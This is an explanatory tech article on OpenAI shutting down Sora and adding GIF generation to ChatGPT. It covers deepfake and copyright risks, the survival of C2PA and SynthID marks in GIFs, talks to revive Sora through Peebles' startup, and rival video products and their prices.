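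The safeguards also failed some living people. The actor Bryan Cranston found that Sora 2 had reproduced his face and voice without his consent. On October 20, OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, and said it had strengthened its protections.

OpenAI's copyright policy changed in a similar way. At first, companies had to tell OpenAI if they didn't want their characters in Sora, and the feed quickly filled with familiar cartoon characters in scenes their owners had never approved. On October 3, Altman promised rights holders more detailed control, closer to the advance permission OpenAI required for people's faces. The unfinished Disney deal would have gone further by licensing characters for both videos and ChatGPT images.

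In each case, OpenAI introduced a fairly permissive rule and tightened it after people complained. It responded quickly for a large company, but a clip can spread widely in a day.

When OpenAI closed Sora, civil society critics complained that the company had left people harmed by the videos without redress. The closure stopped users from making new clips but didn't remove copies they had already posted elsewhere. Someone shown in a fake video might want it taken down, or to know who made it. OpenAI's plan to delete Sora users' data protects those users' privacy but could also erase records that would help identify the video's maker.

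### Which of these risks do GIFs share?

Users can misuse a person's likeness in a GIF almost as easily as they could in a Sora video, because they can start with a photo. Images 2.5 also made the underlying pictures more realistic, which OpenAI warned could, without safeguards, make deepfakes of real people and events more believable.

Because GIFs have no sound, they can't make a politician appear to say something in their own voice, which was one of Sora 2's most serious risks. A GIF can show the politician's lips moving, but someone has to add the false words in a caption. At five frames a second, the movement also looks more like animation than camera footage, so a fake GIF is less likely to convince people that an event took place.

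A fake GIF can do harm even when everyone who sees it knows it's fake. A sexualised loop of a classmate, for example, can still humiliate her. Bullies may find a short loop more useful than a long video because it plays automatically in a group chat and keeps repeating.

The copyright problem is also much the same. Cartoon characters suit GIFs well because viewers don't expect a drawing to move like a filmed person. People have also used clips of famous characters as reaction images for years. Even a nine-frame loop can show a recognisable character doing something the owner would never allow.

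The Sora app had a feed that could show a harmful clip to many strangers, but OpenAI could remove the clip from that feed. ChatGPT users mostly share GIFs through other companies' apps, where OpenAI can't remove them. The GIF tool may also reach far more people, because ChatGPT has a far larger audience than the Sora app ever had. The total harm could therefore be larger even if each GIF carries less risk than a Sora video.

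### Do provenance marks survive in a GIF?

Safety checks can't stop every misleading picture, so OpenAI also marks its images as AI-made. It described two kinds of marks for Images 2.5. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a signed record of the file's origin. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, hides a watermark in the pixels. OpenAI applies SynthID to pictures from ChatGPT, Codex and the API, and acknowledges that no single method is enough.

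The C2PA standard supports GIFs, so a GIF can carry a record of its origin as long as nobody changes the file. But websites often convert GIFs when people post them. Imgur and X, for example, turn them into silent video files, which load faster. Unless the website copies the record and signs the new version, the link to OpenAI is lost, even if nobody intended to deceive.

SynthID should last longer because it is part of the picture. DeepMind designed it to withstand common changes such as cropping and compression. GIFs are a harder test because reducing a frame to 256 colours alters most of its pixels, and a website may then shrink the GIF and compress it again as video. But a nine-frame GIF offers nine chances to find the watermark.

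It isn't clear how often SynthID survives all these steps. OpenAI lists provenance among the subjects of its system card for Images 2.6, but a result for still images wouldn't show how well the watermark survives in GIFs. A useful test would measure how often a detector still finds the watermark after someone posts a GIF on a popular site and another person downloads it.

Even a durable watermark helps only when someone checks for it, and few people will run a detector on a reaction image before forwarding it. A GIF without a watermark isn't necessarily real, since it may have lost its mark or come from a tool that never adds one.

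## What has OpenAI done about video since closing Sora, and what do rivals offer?

OpenAI hasn't released a video model since it closed Sora, and there is no public sign that it is training one. It has reportedly discussed letting a startup revive Sora for filmmakers in exchange for shares. Several rivals have put video generation into their chat assistants, while ChatGPT offers GIFs.

### The talks to revive Sora

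The best evidence that Sora may return is an October 2026 report in The Information, *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. According to a Chinese summary by 智东西, *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), OpenAI was negotiating with a startup that makes AI video for filmmakers. The startup would adapt Sora and sell software or services based on it, and OpenAI would receive a stake of undisclosed size. Neither company had commented publicly, and no report of a signed deal has emerged since.

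Bill Peebles, the former head of Sora, founded the startup with Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox. Katzenberg co-founded the film studio DreamWorks and later Quibi, an app for short, professionally made shows that closed in 2020 after about eight months. Katzenberg and Jaswa also run the investment firm WndrCo.

OpenAI and the startup hadn't settled whether OpenAI would share Sora's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With the weights, the startup could run Sora on its own chips and train it further, for example on a studio's old cartoons. AI companies usually guard their weights because a copy is hard to take back. But Peebles already knows how OpenAI trained Sora, so sharing the weights with his company would reveal less than sharing them with a stranger.

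The choice also matters because OpenAI is short of chips. If OpenAI kept the weights and ran Sora for the startup, it would again have to reserve computing power for video, while handing over the weights would leave the startup to find the chips.

Even then, a tool for professionals might need far fewer chips than the Sora app did. If 10,000 filmmakers each made 20 ten-second clips a day, they would make 200,000 clips, about a quarter of the 770,000 implied by the Wall Street Journal's estimate of Sora's losses. Filmmakers may want longer and sharper clips, which would offset some of the reduction in chips, but a studio can pay much more for a clip than someone who wants to amuse a friend.

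A month earlier, the startup seemed to have a different plan. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* described a company that would train its own video models, and said the founders were talking to potential investors. 智东西 names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one of them. The startup could do both, selling an adapted Sora while it trains a replacement, or it may have found that starting from a finished model was cheaper.

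### Is OpenAI working on a new video model?

OpenAI's executives have said little that would commit the company to returning to video or staying out of it. Altman said in the spring that he still loved generative video, but he gave no plan to release any. Brockman explained that Sora belonged to a separate branch of research. OpenAI would have to start funding that branch again, which is a reason to expect no quick return.

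The October report is also indirect evidence against a new video model. If OpenAI expected to launch a better video product soon, it would have less reason to help a startup sell the old one. It might, however, want to serve filmmakers through a partner and keep a consumer product for itself. 智东西 mentions no new OpenAI video model, and the coverage of the talks mentions no job posting for one.

Peebles's departure would make a restart harder because OpenAI has now lost both research leads from the first Sora. The other, Tim Brooks, left for Google DeepMind, a competitor, in October 2024. Peebles's new company may also become a competitor. It is unclear how many of their colleagues have followed them.

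OpenAI has left its launch announcement for Sora 2, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), on its website, with a notice that the product is no longer available and an invitation to create images in ChatGPT instead. The original text calls the first Sora "the GPT‑1 moment for video", after the small language model that began the GPT series in 2018. OpenAI evidently expected many more generations of video models at the time.

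### World simulation and robotics

When OpenAI closed Sora, it said that the remaining researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robots. OpenAI had already written in the Sora 2 announcement that the team had focused on world simulation since early 2024, and that such systems would be critical for training AI to understand the physical world deeply.

A world simulator predicts what will happen next in a scene. A robot could use one to practise picking up a glass thousands of times without breaking any. Sora could produce a plausible video of a hand lifting a glass from a written description. A simulator for robots has to respond to a particular action, such as closing the gripper by another centimetre, and predict the result accurately. Viewers may forgive a glass that bends instead of shattering, but a robot that practised with it could learn to squeeze too hard.

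The best test of the simulator would be whether robots do better at real tasks after practising in it. 智东西 reports that OpenAI restarted its robotics work in the months before October but mentions no such results. Progress in robotics wouldn't necessarily lead to a new video product, because OpenAI could use the simulator only internally, and the simulator's footage might be useful for training robots but dull to watch.

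Some of OpenAI's competitors sell video tools and also research world models. Google DeepMind sells the Veo video models, and in August 2025 it showed Genie 3, which creates scenes users can move around in for a few minutes. In December 2025, the video company Runway introduced a family of world models, including one for robotics. Both companies can use what they learn from one kind of work in the other, while OpenAI has kept only the research.

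### OpenAI's other new projects

OpenAI seems to have become less committed since March to its promise to focus on fewer things. Besides the robotics work, 智东西 lists an expensive project to build a personal device and a new division for "creator products", led by a co-founder of Patreon, a website where fans pay artists and other creators directly. 智东西 interprets these moves as OpenAI expanding its side projects again.

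The creator division is the most likely to matter for video, since many people on Patreon make videos or podcasts. But 智东西 doesn't say what the division will make, and a company can also help creators by editing their scripts or managing their subscriptions. If OpenAI can now fund and staff work on a device and robots, a shortage of money or staff is less likely to explain why it has stayed out of video. A shortage of chips could still be the obstacle, because a device in development doesn't need them to serve millions of users.

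### Where OpenAI now puts its creative tools

OpenAI offers Images 2.6 through ChatGPT, Codex and the API, and has not built another social app for what people make with it. People share their GIFs on other services, such as WhatsApp and Instagram. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to attract an audience or run a feed, but it can't show ads next to the GIFs once they leave ChatGPT.

Putting the image model inside Codex suits people who need a picture as part of a larger job. A developer who asks Codex to build a bakery website can have it make the pictures too, without switching programs.

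OpenAI appears to have only partly carried out its plan to merge ChatGPT, Codex and a web browser into one "superapp". One executive, Tibo Sottiaux, runs both ChatGPT and Codex, and the two products use the same image model. But in its November announcement, OpenAI still listed them as separate places to use Images 2.6.

The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off*, from October, describes much of the industry as fixated on new assistants from OpenAI and Meta while video AI enjoyed "a quiet renaissance". Personal assistants were one of the two priorities that Brockman named after Sora closed. Utopai, a startup that uses AI to produce films and series, had reached a valuation of at least $1 billion. The newsletter also cites Katzenberg's startup and the growth of Higgsfield, the video company whose head of product praised Images 2.5 in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI can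 thus make some money from the video boom by selling still images to video companies.

### What OpenAI expects people to do with GIFs

OpenAI suggests using GIFs for reaction images and memes, which are for ordinary users, and for animated mascots, product loops and storyboards, which are mostly for people at work. A mascot or product loop can be used as is. For example, a bakery could put a GIF of steam rising from a loaf in its newsletter. A GIF is more practical than a video there because many email programs don't play video.

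Creators who use a GIF as a storyboard have to make the finished video with another company's tool. Nemo Video, which sells video software, describes a workflow that uses still frames. The creator makes the storyboard with OpenAI's image model and approves the frames. A video model then turns each frame into a short clip, and the creator joins the clips in an editing program.

Nemo Video recommends Kling 3.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, for cheap animation of several shots, at about $0.10 a second, and Google's Veo 3.1 for videos that need sound. It advises creators to stay with one model, because switching midway usually causes a visible change of style. For comic series on TikTok and Instagram, it suggests clips of three to five seconds.

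At that price, a 40-second sketch made of ten four-second clips would cost $4, or $12 if the creator kept only one clip in three. An animated storyboard could reduce the number of discarded clips by showing that a joke doesn't work before the creator pays for video. How much it saves depends on how OpenAI bills GIFs. If a six-frame GIF costs 4.1 cents, a creator could test nine versions of a movement for the 40 cents that one clip costs. If it costs 25 cents, they could test only one.

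The movement in the GIF doesn't carry over automatically, either. Many video models start from a still picture, so the creator has to choose a frame and describe the movement again. Veo 3.1 also accepts a first and a last frame, so a creator who made the GIF as a rough test could take two matching stills from it and have Veo fill in the movement between them.

### What users can get from other companies

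Google's Gemini can turn a photo of a ginger cat into an eight-second video in which the cat moves smoothly and meows. ChatGPT's default GIF of the same cat lasts 1.8 seconds and is silent. The table lists well-known alternatives. The limits and prices date from around each product's release, and the companies may since have raised the limits, cut the prices or released newer models.

| Product | Released | Longest single clip | Sound | Price or plan | In a chat assistant? |
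|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Veo 3.1 | October 2025 | 8 seconds | Yes | $0.40 a second for developers, or a paid Gemini plan from about $20 a month | Yes, Gemini |
| xAI Grok Imagine 1.0 | February 2026 | 10 seconds | Yes | About $0.07 a second for developers | Yes, Grok |
| Meta Vibes | September 2025 | A few seconds | Users can add music | Free | Yes, Meta AI |
| ByteDance Seedance 2.0 | February 2026 | 15 seconds | Yes | Paid membership of ByteDance's Jimeng app | Yes, Doubao |
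| Kuaishou Kling 3.0 | February 2026 | 15 seconds | Yes | About $0.10 a second | No, its own app and website |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | December 2025 | 10 seconds | Yes | Plans from $12 a month, billed yearly | No, its own app and website |

Kling is the closest to Sora 2 in price. An eight-second clip cost $0.80 with Sora 2 and costs about the same with Kling. A clip of that length costs about $0.56 with xAI's model and $3.20 with the standard version of Veo 3.1. Google also launched a faster version of Veo at $0.15 a second, or $1.20 for eight seconds. Developers could therefore still buy affordable video after Sora closed, but they had to rewrite their software and prompts.

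Google's approach is closest to what OpenAI planned and then dropped. Google put Veo inside Gemini but kept computing costs under control by limiting it to paying subscribers, who at first got only a few clips a day. Google has an advantage over OpenAI, however, because it designs its own AI chips and depends less on scarce ones from Nvidia.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, made video a prominent part of Grok and of the social network X. According to The Information, xAI and Google both pressed ahead with video while OpenAI was cutting its server-intensive side projects. xAI already had a social network on which to show the results, whereas OpenAI had to build an audience for the Sora app from nothing.

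Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI videos, five days before OpenAI launched the Sora app. People can make a video or change someone else's, then share the result on Instagram or Facebook. In early 2026, weeks before OpenAI gave up on the Sora app, Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app. Meta can promote Vibes to billions of existing users and fund it from its advertising business, so it can tolerate weak early numbers for longer than OpenAI could.

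ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 accepts pictures, video and sound as references, a wider mix than the other products allow. This is useful for storyboards, because a creator could convert a ChatGPT GIF to a video file and ask Seedance to follow its movement. Seedance ran into the same trouble as Sora. Within days of its release, Disney sent ByteDance a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. By leaving video, OpenAI avoided at least some disputes of this kind.

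Runway sells mainly to people who make films and advertisements. It gives them detailed control over the camera and characters, which most users of a chat assistant don't need. Katzenberg and Peebles would compete for many of the same customers.

### What happened to products that relied on Sora?

The most visible product that depended on Sora was OpenAI and Disney's planned selection of fans' videos for Disney+. No replacement has been reported. On April 2, nine days after OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Still in Talks With Disney* (Weprin, 2026) reported that the two companies were still talking.

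OpenAI's original agreement with Disney also covered still images in ChatGPT, so part of it could have survived without Sora. GIFs would complicate a new agreement, because Disney might be happy to license a picture of Simba but want more say over how he moves. The companies would also have to decide whether an animation counts as an image.

Microsoft also used the first Sora model in Bing Video Creator, which launched in June 2025 and let people make free five-second clips in the Bing app. Microsoft can host OpenAI's models on its own cloud, so the September closure of OpenAI's Sora API didn't necessarily end Microsoft's access. Smaller companies that relied on the API had to find another supplier or remove the feature. The change was easiest for services that already offered several video models, since they could drop Sora and keep the rest.

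OpenAI promised a video feature for ChatGPT itself but dropped it before releasing it. GIFs are the closest thing ChatGPT users have received, though OpenAI hasn't described them as a substitute.

### How journalists interpreted the GIF release

Most articles about the GIF release explained how to use the tool or tested it on a pet, and few considered what it might mean for OpenAI's plans.

*You can now generate and edit GIFs with ChatGPT* (Carson, 2026), an Engadget guide published 11 days after the announcement, presents the tool as a way to find the right reaction when familiar GIFs, such as Homer Simpson backing into a hedge, have become stale. On this view, ChatGPT competes more with GIF libraries such as Giphy than with video generators. That fits how many people use GIFs, but libraries have the advantage of offering clips the recipient has seen before, and recognising the clip is part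 of the joke.

gen-ai.news came closest to answering whether OpenAI was returning to video. It wrote that GIFs bring OpenAI's image tools closer to lightweight motion graphics "without crossing fully into video generation territory", and called the release a steady, incremental step. Its reason was the short animated output. But gen-ai.news is a small site that mostly summarises announcements, and it offered no reporting from inside OpenAI.

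The reports about Sora's possible revival appeared three weeks before the GIF release. They concerned filmmakers who might pay a startup for finished footage, while OpenAI made GIFs available to all ChatGPT users, including free users.
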